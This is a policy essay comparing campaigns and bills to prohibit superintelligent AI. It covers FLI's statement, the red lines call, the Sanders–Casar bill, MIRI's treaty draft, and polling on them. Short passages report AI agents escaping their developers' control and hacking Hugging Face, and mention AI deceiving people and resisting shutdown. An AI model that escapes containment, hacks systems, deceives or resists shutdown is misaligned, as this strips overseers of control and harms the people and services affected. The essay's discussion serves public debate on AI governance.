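Private members' bills without government support hardly ever become law. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) points out that they serve mostly to raise awareness. The Commons had scheduled the bill's second reading, normally the first full debate, for Friday 13 November. It seems that no such debate took place, since Davies (2026) reported on 18 November, in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, was still preparing to lead the first debate of its kind. ControlAI's supporters have also asked Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue a treaty, which he could do without passing the bill.

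### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, proposed a moratorium on new data centres earlier in 2026. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, quoted FLI's letter of March 2023. On 3 September he went further, announcing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Representative Greg Casar of Texas. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

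The sponsors pointed to recent incidents in which AI systems had escaped their developers' control. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, they noted that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their safeguards fell behind. They said none of the companies had taken "meaningful steps" to keep that promise.

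The bill proposed by Casar and Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before releasing a model, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could spend 20 years in prison, and companies could face dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also pursue a worldwide ban through treaties and export controls.

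Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence broadly, as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. That is closer to AGI than to superintelligence as FLI uses the term. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, so the permanent ban, read literally, could apply to a product already on sale.

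Del Schlangen makes a similar objection in *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. He argues that, by its sponsors' own description of today's models, the bill would outlaw what the frontier labs run now. The bill also bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to hack into computers. The sponsors had said that today's models can automate such research and hack into computers. Schlangen is probably right about the text. Sanders might answer that he intends this, since he wants advanced development to pause anyway, but Casar has assured people that the bill would not pause all AI.

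The bill's supporters included employees of AI companies, among them Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer. Scholz thought the current path would most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) includes both men's statements and gives the bill "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. That same week, President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

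The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same dangers, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse the ban. Roll Call reported that its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, wanted "a more measured approach". The Alliance had itself called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping, but it could now present itself as more moderate than the sponsors.

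The bill is before the Senate as S. 5493 and will lapse if Congress does not pass it by the end of the current term on 3 January 2027. In early November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. A day later Casar posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. He has since proposed a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would cover only recursive self-improvement, and he thinks some Republicans might support it. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and, as Reason notes, never defines it.

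## The two appeals of autumn 2025, for red lines and for a prohibition

A year before Sobel and Sanders announced their bills, campaigners published two international appeals. On 22 September 2025, one group asked governments to agree on red lines for AI, and on 22 October FLI called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The people who signed both included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Yuval Noah Harari, former Irish president Mary Robinson and the actor Stephen Fry.

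### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the red lines appeal at a meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary. Three groups had organised it: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, which advises governments on AI, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Russell founded. More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). More than 300 people and 90 organisations have since signed.

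The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They do not name any specific red lines. On the campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the organisers say that scientists and diplomats should define the lines, and they offer examples without asking anyone to endorse them. Some concern what people do with AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons or score citizens for their social behaviour. Others concern what an AI system does or can do, such as copying itself without permission or helping someone make a biological weapon.

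Leaving the list open made the appeal easy to sign, both for people who want only to keep AI away from nuclear weapons and for people who want to outlaw self-improving AI. Several senior people at the frontier labs signed, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, who runs information security at Anthropic. The Chinese AI company Z.ai signed as an organisation.

Two of the examples come close to FLI's later demand. One would ban the development of systems that can significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. The other would ban systems that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose control of them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, the second rule would already ban it.

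Red lines could be stricter than a ban on superintelligence if developers have to prove that their systems will not cross them. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, argues that regulators should first define each line precisely enough to test, and that developers should then have to prove compliance. Self-replication is fairly easy to define because it involves identifiable actions, but "power-seeking" is much harder, since a system that requests more computing time for a harmless task is also acquiring resources. The essay also considers whether developers of today's language models could prove compliance even with a perfectly defined line, and concludes that "probably they cannot", because nobody fully understands how these models work inside and users keep finding prompts that get round their safeguards.

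The essay accepts that developers who cannot prove compliance must redesign their systems. But one of its examples is a rule that an AI system must never pass itself off as human, even when a user tells it to. No developer of a current chatbot could prove that with high confidence. Strictly applied, the rule would stop the release of systems far below superintelligence, which FLI's prohibition would not cover. A regulator could avoid this by accepting good test results in place of proof, but red lines would then lose much of their appeal.

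### What came of the deadline

Even if the organisers' plan for 2026 had succeeded, governments would have ended the year at the start of treaty talks, without the working, enforceable agreement the signatories had asked for. The organisers hoped governments would endorse a first set of red lines at a summit in India in February and refine them at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, either the UN General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them.

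Some of the groundwork did get done. The organisers report six workshops in five countries, at which they say the same six dangers came up independently every time:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- harm to children

People who attend a workshop on red lines probably favour them already, so this is modest evidence of wider agreement. A Commission official noted in the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that the Geneva meeting of 6 and 7 July was the first at which all UN members gathered specifically to discuss AI governance.

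Governments paid the idea much more attention in September 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out over the summer and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). On 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control. Their leaders urged binding safety measures, according to the Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

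President Trump, however, told the General Assembly on 22 September that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports. The next day the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that such talks must not "drift toward global governance". The two leading AI powers did reach a narrow deal on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

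On 24 September two of the call's organisers, CeSIA and The Future Society, issued a new appeal with AI Safety Connect. Their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) reminded governments of the deadline and asked them to open negotiations "now". Talks that had yet to begin in late September could not be expected to produce a finished agreement by December. Two months later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That would be late 2027, so the original deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement.

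### What the Statement on Superintelligence asks for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its own appeal on 22 October 2025, a month after the red lines call and five weeks after Yudkowsky and Soares's book. FLI's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* confirms the date, though some of FLI's pages about the appeal carry other dates, including 27 March 2026.

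In a single sentence, the signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong support from the public. Even a design that scientists agreed was safe would therefore remain prohibited if the public rejected it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* defines superintelligence in a preamble, outside the sentence that people endorse, as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A system that surpassed every scientist and programmer alive but remained a poor judge of people might not qualify. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower bar, with AI that outperforms all humans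 at "most" cognitive tasks. The same system would probably count as superintelligence under that definition. A legislator would have to choose between the two, and with models as capable as those of December 2026, the choice could matter soon.

The first condition is also stricter than it looks, because scientists must agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely. Some newspapers paraphrased this as agreement that it *can* be, which is a much easier test. If a laboratory found a safe method but its competitors ignored it because it was slow or expensive, scientists could agree that safety was possible and still expect a disaster. Read literally, the condition therefore covers the conduct of companies and governments as well as the state of the science.

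The second condition, public agreement, reflects an objection in the March 2023 letter that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide whether people build machines that might replace them. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, said at the launch that nobody developing these systems had been "asking humanity if this is OK". Someone who thought the alignment problem was solved could still support the prohibition on this ground. But FLI does not explain which public has to agree or how anyone would find out, and an American opinion poll would not show whether Indonesians agree.

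Russell, who signed, described the demand much more mildly, as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but only a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology whose developers think it might cause human extinction. His point is fair, though limited. Nobody calls the rules on new medicines a ban on medicine, although companies may not sell a drug until they have shown that it is safe enough.

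FLI's proposal differs from drug approval in two ways. A drug company may make a new drug and test it before approval, whereas FLI's text forbids *development*, so the evidence of safety would have to come from theory or from weaker systems. A drug company can also win approval by doing the required work, but an AI developer's work can't guarantee a scientific consensus, let alone public enthusiasm. The signatories' own word, "prohibition", is therefore the more accurate term.

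### From closing the gates to one sentence

FLI had worked out much of the reasoning before it wrote the statement. In March 2025 Aguirre published *Keep the Future Human*, a long essay arguing that people should "close the gates" to AGI as well as superintelligence. He reinterpreted AGI as *autonomous general intelligence*, and treated autonomy, generality and intelligence as properties that an AI system can have to different degrees. A program that predicts protein shapes is highly intelligent in one narrow field. A chatbot is general but, at least in its original form, does little on its own. Aguirre thought people could keep such systems as tools. He worried about systems that combine high levels of all three properties, because these could replace people and would be very hard to control.

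The division supports the argument Aguirre had made in 2024, that better healthcare and scientific discovery do not depend on vastly more powerful systems. FLI used it again at the launch of the statement, saying that the signatories were calling for controllable tools "rather than slowing down AI development". It is an open question whether tools can deliver most of the benefits. Companies have been giving their systems more autonomy because customers find autonomous systems more useful.

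Aguirre proposed four measures to close the gates. Governments would track the computing power used for large models and put a hard cap on how much anyone could use to train or run one. They would also make developers strictly liable for harm from highly autonomous, general and capable systems, and regulate AI in tiers, with the strictest rules for the most dangerous kinds. FLI later offered more than $100,000 in prizes for videos and other digital work that spread the essay's ideas.

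The October statement is milder than the essay in that Aguirre wanted to stop short of AGI, while the signatories ask only for a stop before superintelligence. One signatory objected to drawing the line there. He argued that nobody can be confident a given project will lead to AGI and no further, since a developer with a true AGI could simply run it faster or copy it. In its own poll just before the launch, FLI told respondents that many researchers expect superintelligence to follow AGI within months or even weeks. If so, a prohibition that begins at superintelligence leaves almost no margin for error. A line at superintelligence makes more sense as a way to gather signatures, because people who want human-level AI for its economic benefits can still accept it.

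### A coalition from Bannon to the Pope's adviser

More than 700 people had signed when FLI released the statement. The Daily Beast reported more than 2,000 signatures in its launch coverage, and FLI counted more than 15,000 by that evening. Within days the total had passed the 31,810 signatures that the pause letter gathered in more than three years. Within weeks it passed 50,000 and approached 65,000, and by August 2026 it stood at 134,015. At least 5,000 of those signatures came from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

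The signatories were more notable for their variety than their number. They included Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Turning Point USA, the conservative youth organisation, reported the appeal on its website without hostility. The most senior military signatory was Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. The religious signatories included Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, and the American evangelical leaders Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore. Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the singer Kate Bush and the musician will.i.am brought attention from people who do not normally read about AI policy. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction sentence in 2023 but did not sign this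 appeal.

Moore may have been the most useful recruit, since he was an early supporter of Trump and the White House was hostile. Kratsios had recently dismissed the "existential risk" of AI, and David Sacks, then the administration's AI czar, had just accused an Anthropic executive of "fear-mongering", according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. (FLI is a donor to Transformer's publisher, as the article discloses.)

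Like the signatories of 2023, these people had different things in mind. Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. Robinson wrote about human rights. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that imitates people, "grooms" children and makes money from advertising, and said that this was what big technology companies meant by superintelligence. FLI did not mean this, and a company could stop all of it without getting closer to meeting the two conditions. His signature is evidence that he was angry at the companies, but only weak evidence that he supported the policy.

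The preamble partly allows for signatories who disagree about the reasons. FLI wrote that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, the same purpose CAIS gave for its sentence in 2023. A list of names can serve that purpose despite such disagreement.

### What the poll asked

FLI released a poll alongside the statement, partly to show that the second condition was far from met. The consultancy Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

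Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The description included examples, such as inventing new technologies and designing better AI systems. It added that proponents expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. Respondents rated six possible benefits and six risks as reasons for or against development, and the pollster also asked how such AI should be developed. The answers fall into these groups:

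| View on superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe | 34% |
| In between ("ambiguous") | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | about 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |
| Not sure or no answer | about 4% |

The 64% figure that FLI publicised is the sum of the first two rows. In its press release, FLI said this group believed superintelligence should not be developed until there is scientific agreement on its safety. That description matches the statement's first condition, but not quite the answers people gave. Almost half of the group wanted superintelligence never to be developed, whatever scientists agreed, and the pollster's summary of the other option does not specify who would confirm that it was safe.

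A separate question asked people how far they supported several approaches to AI development. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, 12% opposed strong regulation, and 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until somebody proves it safe. Respondents could support more than one approach, and many must have supported both regulated development and a pause. The figures show a strong wish for caution, but not which policy people would choose if they could have only one.

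Max Tegmark, FLI's president, went further at the launch, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." He apparently got this figure by subtracting from 100% the 5% who wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible. The remaining 95% includes people who were unsure, people in the ambiguous group, and the 11% or so who would leave development to normal business processes, which led companies to race.

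Another part of the same survey undermines the 5% figure as a measure of support for the status quo. When the pollster asked about "unrestricted development" as one approach among several, 39% of the people who knew least about AI's current abilities supported it, as did 52% of those who work in AI. The low-knowledge group made up 15% of the sample, so its supporters alone were almost 6% of all respondents, which is already more than 5%. The safer conclusion is that about two thirds of Americans did not want anyone to build superhuman AI on the terms that prevailed in 2025. That is still a large majority, though smaller than the one Tegmark claimed.

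The survey has weaknesses of its own. When asked about the possible extinction of humanity, 66% of respondents called it a good reason not to develop superhuman AI and 23% called it a bad reason. Some probably misread the question, which asked them to rate reasons for *not* doing something, because it is hard to believe that nearly a quarter of Americans are unconcerned about extinction. FLI also emphasised that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards, but part of that link was built into the knowledge test. Respondents earned credit for recognising that AI can already deceive people and resist being shut down, and anyone who believes those things is likely to be more worried.

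A later poll suggests that people's answers depend heavily on the options they are given. The AI Policy Institute (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and found that a majority preferred measures for deploying AI safely to both an outright ban and a hands-off approach. This is consistent with FLI's poll, in which only 30% wanted superhuman AI never to exist, but it suggests that a politician who promised a ban would find fewer supporters than one who promised strict rules.

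### Objections and replies

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, made the most substantial criticism. He thought the statement was silly and counterproductive because it left out everything difficult. Any real version of the policy, he argued, "would not feel nice to sign". To stop superintelligence everywhere, somebody would need the power to inspect and halt AI projects in every country. Ball feared a global body with essentially unchecked power more than the problem it was meant to solve. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the appeal a "Stop AI" letter.

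The writer Scott Alexander defended the statement as a first step. He argued that people often have to show that many of them want something before anyone will design it, and he asked why even Ball's version of the policy would be worse than doing nothing. The Center for AI Safety reported that others defended the statement on the same ground. Tegmark compared it to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters could rightly demand a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour is far easier to police, which is true, since an inspector can see a child in a factory. But the comparison shows that it can be reasonable to demand a law before drafting it.

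Ball's better objection was to the safety condition, because he could not see how research would continue under it. He said he would have kept quiet about a statement that superintelligence should never be built. Scientists can reach a consensus on safety only by studying increasingly capable systems, and nobody knows in advance which of those will be superintelligent. A strict regulator would have to stop the research that could satisfy the condition, while a lenient one might allow the accident that the prohibition is meant to prevent.

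Some defenders replied that the prohibition would bind nobody for years, since most of its critics did not expect superintelligence soon. That was a good debating point in October 2025, but it is no longer a good description of the policy. Over the past year, AI systems have settled famous open problems in mathematics and taken over a growing share of the labs' research, so it would be rash to assume that a ban on superintelligence could be in force without affecting anyone's plans.

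The text also doesn't specify who judges whether there is "scientific consensus". Experts disagree about every step of the argument for danger, and the people who know the most capable systems best often work for the companies that sell them. If "broad" means nearly everyone, a few determined pessimists could keep the ban in place forever, but if it means a bare majority, the ban could be lifted while almost half of all specialists considered the project potentially fatal. A treaty could partly solve this by assigning the judgment to an international expert body and specifying a voting rule, much as the American panel on human cloning wanted a new scientific review before anyone reopened that question. Governments have already set up expert bodies that assess AI risks, including a scientific panel at the UN, and respondents to FLI's poll named international scientific organisations most often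 when asked who should decide about advanced AI. FLI's statement does not propose this, and the choice of members would become intensely political if their vote could allow a technology worth trillions of dollars.

Critics have argued since 2023 that restrictions observed only in the West would give Chinese developers the lead. In response, FLI can point to Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, who signed both its call for a prohibition and the red lines call. Tristan Harris, an American technology critic and another signatory, cited the 2024 agreement in which Presidents Biden and Xi said that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Harris said that Xi had personally asked for it.

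Both points are weak evidence that the United States and China can cooperate. Yao does not speak for his government. The nuclear pledge required almost no sacrifice, since neither country wanted to give a computer control of its missiles, but a prohibition on superintelligence would require both to give up what they may regard as a decisive advantage and to let each other verify compliance. The narrow 2026 deal on AI incidents is slightly better evidence. But the objection assumes that the United States would agree to a prohibition if China did, and since Trump's speech to the General Assembly it has been hard to say which government is the greater obstacle.

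### What a prohibition would require in practice

Campaigners have published several proposals that answer Ball's challenge to write the policy down, some of them before he made it. The proposals differ enormously. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre suggested capping training runs at 10^27 computing operations, roughly fifty times the outside estimates of about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. His cap would probably have allowed every model on sale when he wrote.

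In November 2025, MIRI's researchers published a draft international agreement that would limit AI training runs to 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the estimated total for GPT-4. Runs above 10^22 operations would require monitoring. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and its members would register large collections of AI chips, inspect how their owners used them, and restrict research that could make dangerous systems cheaper to build. Companies could keep running existing models.

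The two limits differ because their proponents disagree about margins of safety. MIRI's researchers want a limit well below the danger point because they expect algorithms to keep improving. Aguirre's cap interferes far less with the industry, but much of the recent progress has come from methods that a cap on training barely affects, which is presumably why he also wanted to limit the computing power used to run models. ControlAI's British bill instead bases its offences mainly on dangerous abilities.

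Ball was therefore right that the sentence conceals hard choices. Someone who signed it because FLI promised not to slow AI down might be surprised that one serious attempt to implement it would outlaw training a model like GPT-4. But the drafts also show that a prohibition could be enforced without a world government. MIRI's version resembles arms control, in which states inspect one another and keep their own police, though inspectors would need very intrusive powers.

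FLI has kept the original wording in use. In March 2026 a coalition of conservative, progressive and civil society groups issued the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a longer list of principles that repeats the clause on superintelligence with its two conditions. But FLI's demands for immediate government action were more specific. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), issued during the UN meetings that September, calls on every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, to hold executives criminally liable for significant harm, and to shut non-compliant companies out of their markets. It also demands a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". In the same week, the organisers of the red lines call made a limit on recursive self-improvement their first request, and FLI signed their appeal.

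The new target is easier to enforce than a ban on superintelligence, because an inspector can examine how a company does its research without comparing a finished machine with all of humanity. It still needs a threshold, because AI already writes most of the code at the leading labs and someone will have to decide how much of the remaining work people must do themselves.

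## How the demands compare, clause by clause

The table uses the seven questions from the opening section to compare six texts in order of date, including a 22-word sentence and a magazine article. Some answers come from the organisers' explanations rather than the words people signed, and the table attributes those to the organisers.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | TIME article, March 2023 | Extinction sentence, May 2023 | UK parliamentarians' statement, from late 2024 | Red lines call, September 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 |
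|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom do the signatories address? | All AI labs, then governments if the labs fail to act | Governments everywhere | Nobody in particular | The UK government | Governments | Nobody by name |
| What is to stop? | Training of stronger models | All large training runs and GPU clusters | Nothing | Nothing specific | Uses and behaviours still to be agreed | Development of superintelligence |
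| At what threshold? | "More powerful than GPT-4" | A falling cap on computing power, with no number | None | "The most powerful AI systems", with no definition | Organisers: scientists and diplomats should define it | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks |
| For how long? | At least six months | Indefinitely | No answer | No answer | Organisers: no exceptions "under any circumstances" | No end date |
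| Who must prove what? | Developers, that systems are safe "beyond a reasonable doubt" | By implication, anyone who wants to resume | No answer | No answer | No answer | Anyone who wants to build it, to scientists and the public |
| What would lift the restriction? | Six months and shared safety protocols | No stated condition | No answer | No answer | No answer | Scientific consensus on safety, and public buy-in |
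| Who enforces it? | Outside auditors, with governments as a fallback | Governments, by airstrike if necessary | Nobody | The UK government, through binding regulation | Organisers: national regulators and an international body | Nobody by name |

Only the pause letter has some answer to every question. Yudkowsky's article comes close but does not state what would end the ban. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* looks much firmer than the extinction sentence because it names a government and asks it for a law, but neither text names anything that should stop. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has a deadline and an enforcement plan but does not specify what governments would enforce.

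### Where the demand grew

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote both the pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence, so those two show most clearly how one organisation's request changed. The obvious difference is duration. A lab that followed the letter from the day it was dated could have resumed training on 22 September 2023 if the safety protocols were ready, whereas the 2025 statement sets no end date.

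In 2023 FLI asked the labs to pause and wanted governments to step in if they refused. The 2025 sentence names no addressee, but it implicitly appeals to governments rather than companies, since only a public authority can prohibit others from building something. Max Tegmark's remarks at the launch fit this reading. He told the news agency AFP that companies should not pursue superintelligence without a regulatory framework, SpaceDaily reported.

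The burden of proof shifted less than one might expect, because the Future of Life Institute had already written in 2023 that developers should build powerful systems only once people were confident in them, and that this confidence should "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects". But FLI paired this demanding principle with a weak default. If the experts had produced nothing during the six-month pause, a lab could still have resumed when it ended, and anyone who objected would have had to justify a longer stop. Under the 2025 statement, the ban would stay in place after the same failure, and the lab would have to justify starting.

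Under the 2025 statement, developers would also have to make their case before development. When the six months ran out, FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) recommended that governments license the deployment of powerful systems only if developers proved them "safe, secure, and ethical". That would have let a company train a model before making its case.

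"Development" is also broader than "training". If the result is superintelligence, the term covers post-training, extra computing time, AI systems that improve one another, and the additions to existing models that Sam Altman accused FLI of overlooking in 2023.

### Where it shrank

The 2025 demand is much narrower in scope. The pause letter would have stopped the next generation of ordinary models, the kind that write emails and computer programs. GPT-4 was the first model to use more than 10^25 computing operations in training, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists over 30 publicly announced models above that level by June 2025. If the labs had paused until FLI's safety protocols existed, most of the later models would probably not have been trained, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence would not have delayed any of them.

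FLI also dropped the rest of its 2023 programme, including liability for harm and institutions to help people through the economic disruption. The regulators FLI wanted in 2023 would have dealt with a chatbot that defames people or gives dangerous medical advice, but the prohibition applies to such a chatbot only if it is superintelligent. The word "immediately" is gone too, and the signatories don't specify when the ban should begin, only when it may end.

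Zvi Mowshowitz, who had declined to sign the pause letter, signed the new statement and placed it "in between" the letter and the extinction sentence. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he says the letter called for "prior restraint" on further frontier models, whereas the statement would let companies keep building ordinary AI.

That ranking fairly reflects the immediate burden on the industry, but it leaves out duration. The statement's prohibition is narrower than the letter's short pause but potentially permanent. Which is more demanding depends on how near superintelligence is. If it is thirty years away, the statement would barely affect companies until the 2050s. If Altman was right when he said in September 2025 that it could arrive within five years, FLI was asking the leading companies to give up their main goal at about the time they expected to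 reach it.

The two thresholds also differ in whom they restrict over time. As chips and algorithms improve, a threshold at GPT-4 restricts more developers every year, including many who are nowhere near the frontier. A threshold at superintelligence restricts nobody for years, and then all the leading companies at about the same time. A politician may find it easier to agree to that threshold now, but will meet much stronger resistance when it starts to restrict companies.

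Enforcement would probably also widen the ban's narrow scope. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Scher (2025) presented a treaty proposal based on MIRI's research. He acknowledged that inspectors would find it hard to tell benign AI from dangerous AI, so he proposed banning large-scale training altogether and restricting research. If a workable ban requires these measures, it would cover ordinary models again, and the 2025 demand would be both broader and longer-lasting than the 2023 demand. FLI has not endorsed that version, and Anthony Aguirre's much higher cap on training runs would spare most ordinary models.

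### One training run under six texts

Suppose that in November 2025 a California company wants to train a model somewhat stronger than its last one, which was already well beyond GPT-4. The new model will need more computing power and should write better code, but nobody at the company expects it to outdo every human at nearly everything.

Under the pause letter, the company has to wait, because the letter has no exemption for small steps. It is unclear, though, whether the letter still applies. In a September 2023 headline, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) itself described the letter as expiring, which suggests that the company is free to go ahead. But six months was only a minimum, no lab ever started the pause, and the shared protocols do not exist. If someone renewed the demand in November 2025, it would forbid the run until May 2026 at the earliest. The company might also find a loophole,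 because the letter covers models "more powerful" than GPT-4, but FLI described them as "larger" in its FAQ, and by 2025 a developer could build a more powerful model that wasn't larger.

Yudkowsky would forbid the run and shut down the company's data centres. His cap on computing power falls over time, so the company might not even be allowed to retrain its previous model. He had a second reason for stopping at about this point, unrelated to extinction. He wrote in TIME that if GPT-5 turned out to be as large an advance as GPT-4 had been, nobody could justifiably go on saying that such systems were probably not self-aware. He thought this uncertainty was itself a reason to stop, because "being unsure means you have no idea what you are doing".

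The extinction sentence gives the company no guidance, and its chief executive may well have signed it. The UK parliamentarians' statement gives none either, since a law that barely affected the company could satisfy it. ControlAI asks for more in its statement for Canada, which calls on the Canadian government to negotiate an international regime "to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI". But the company could go ahead under that text too, since its model is not superintelligent.

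The red lines call also sets no rule for the company, because governments have not agreed on any lines. The organisers' examples suggest what the company might face if they did. Their line on weapons of mass destruction concerns deployment, so the company could train a model capable of helping a terrorist and would break the rule only by releasing it. Their line on self-replication also covers development, so training itself might break it. The organisers cite expert forecasts that AI systems could become able to copy themselves and spread across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median forecast of 2027. A careful company would have to test for this during training. If the company were OpenAI, its own policy might stop it first. The organisers quote OpenAI's commitment to "halt further development" of any model with critical hacking abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards.

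The Statement on Superintelligence, the only one of the six texts that calls for a prohibition, is also the only one that clearly permits the company's training run. The model falls below the threshold, the preamble is favorable to "innovative AI tools", and FLI said at the launch that it was not asking for a slowdown. Of the other five texts, two forbid the run (one of them only if somebody renews it) and three don't address it.

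The example also exposes a weakness in the 2025 wording. The company will want to train another model in 2026, again only somewhat stronger than the last, and another after that. If each step is permitted because it is small, the series could lead to superintelligence. Mowshowitz would prevent this by reading the statement to rule out any action with "a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence". A regulator would then assess before each training run how likely the model was to pass the line. This reading better fits what the signatories want, but somebody has to estimate the probability and decide what counts as substantial, and the statement settles neither. The estimate would also depend on how the company meant to use the model, because a modest improvement is much more worrying in a system that will be used to design the next one.

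### An uneven order

The most severe of these demands appeared on the first day, 29 March 2023, when Fortune reported the pause letter and TIME published Yudkowsky's call for an indefinite, worldwide halt. The extinction sentence, two months later, was much milder than either. The British statement, which ControlAI began taking to parliamentarians in December 2024, was also milder than the pause letter. Only the two texts from March 2023 would stop a company from training a slightly better model.

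By 2025, a wider range of people would sign a call for a ban. Yudkowsky had proposed a ban in an article under his own name, while Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI and later his co-author, had signed FLI's letter calling for a six-month pause. In October 2025 Soares and many others signed the call for prohibition, although he would have worded it differently. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to endorse an open letter on AI safety. Some, including Mowshowitz, had not joined earlier appeals. In Continuations' *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, a couple explain why they signed after holding off on other requests to "pause AI".

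Something similar happened in Britain, on a larger scale than the totals suggest. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-writer, reports that the parliamentarians' statement had 125 supporters by May 2026, but only 93 of them sat at Westminster. (Both writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI.) The other 32 sat in the devolved legislatures, so they could not have joined the 70 or more MPs and peers who asked the prime minister for a ban that September. Seventy is high compared with 93, even if some of the 70 had not supported the earlier statement.

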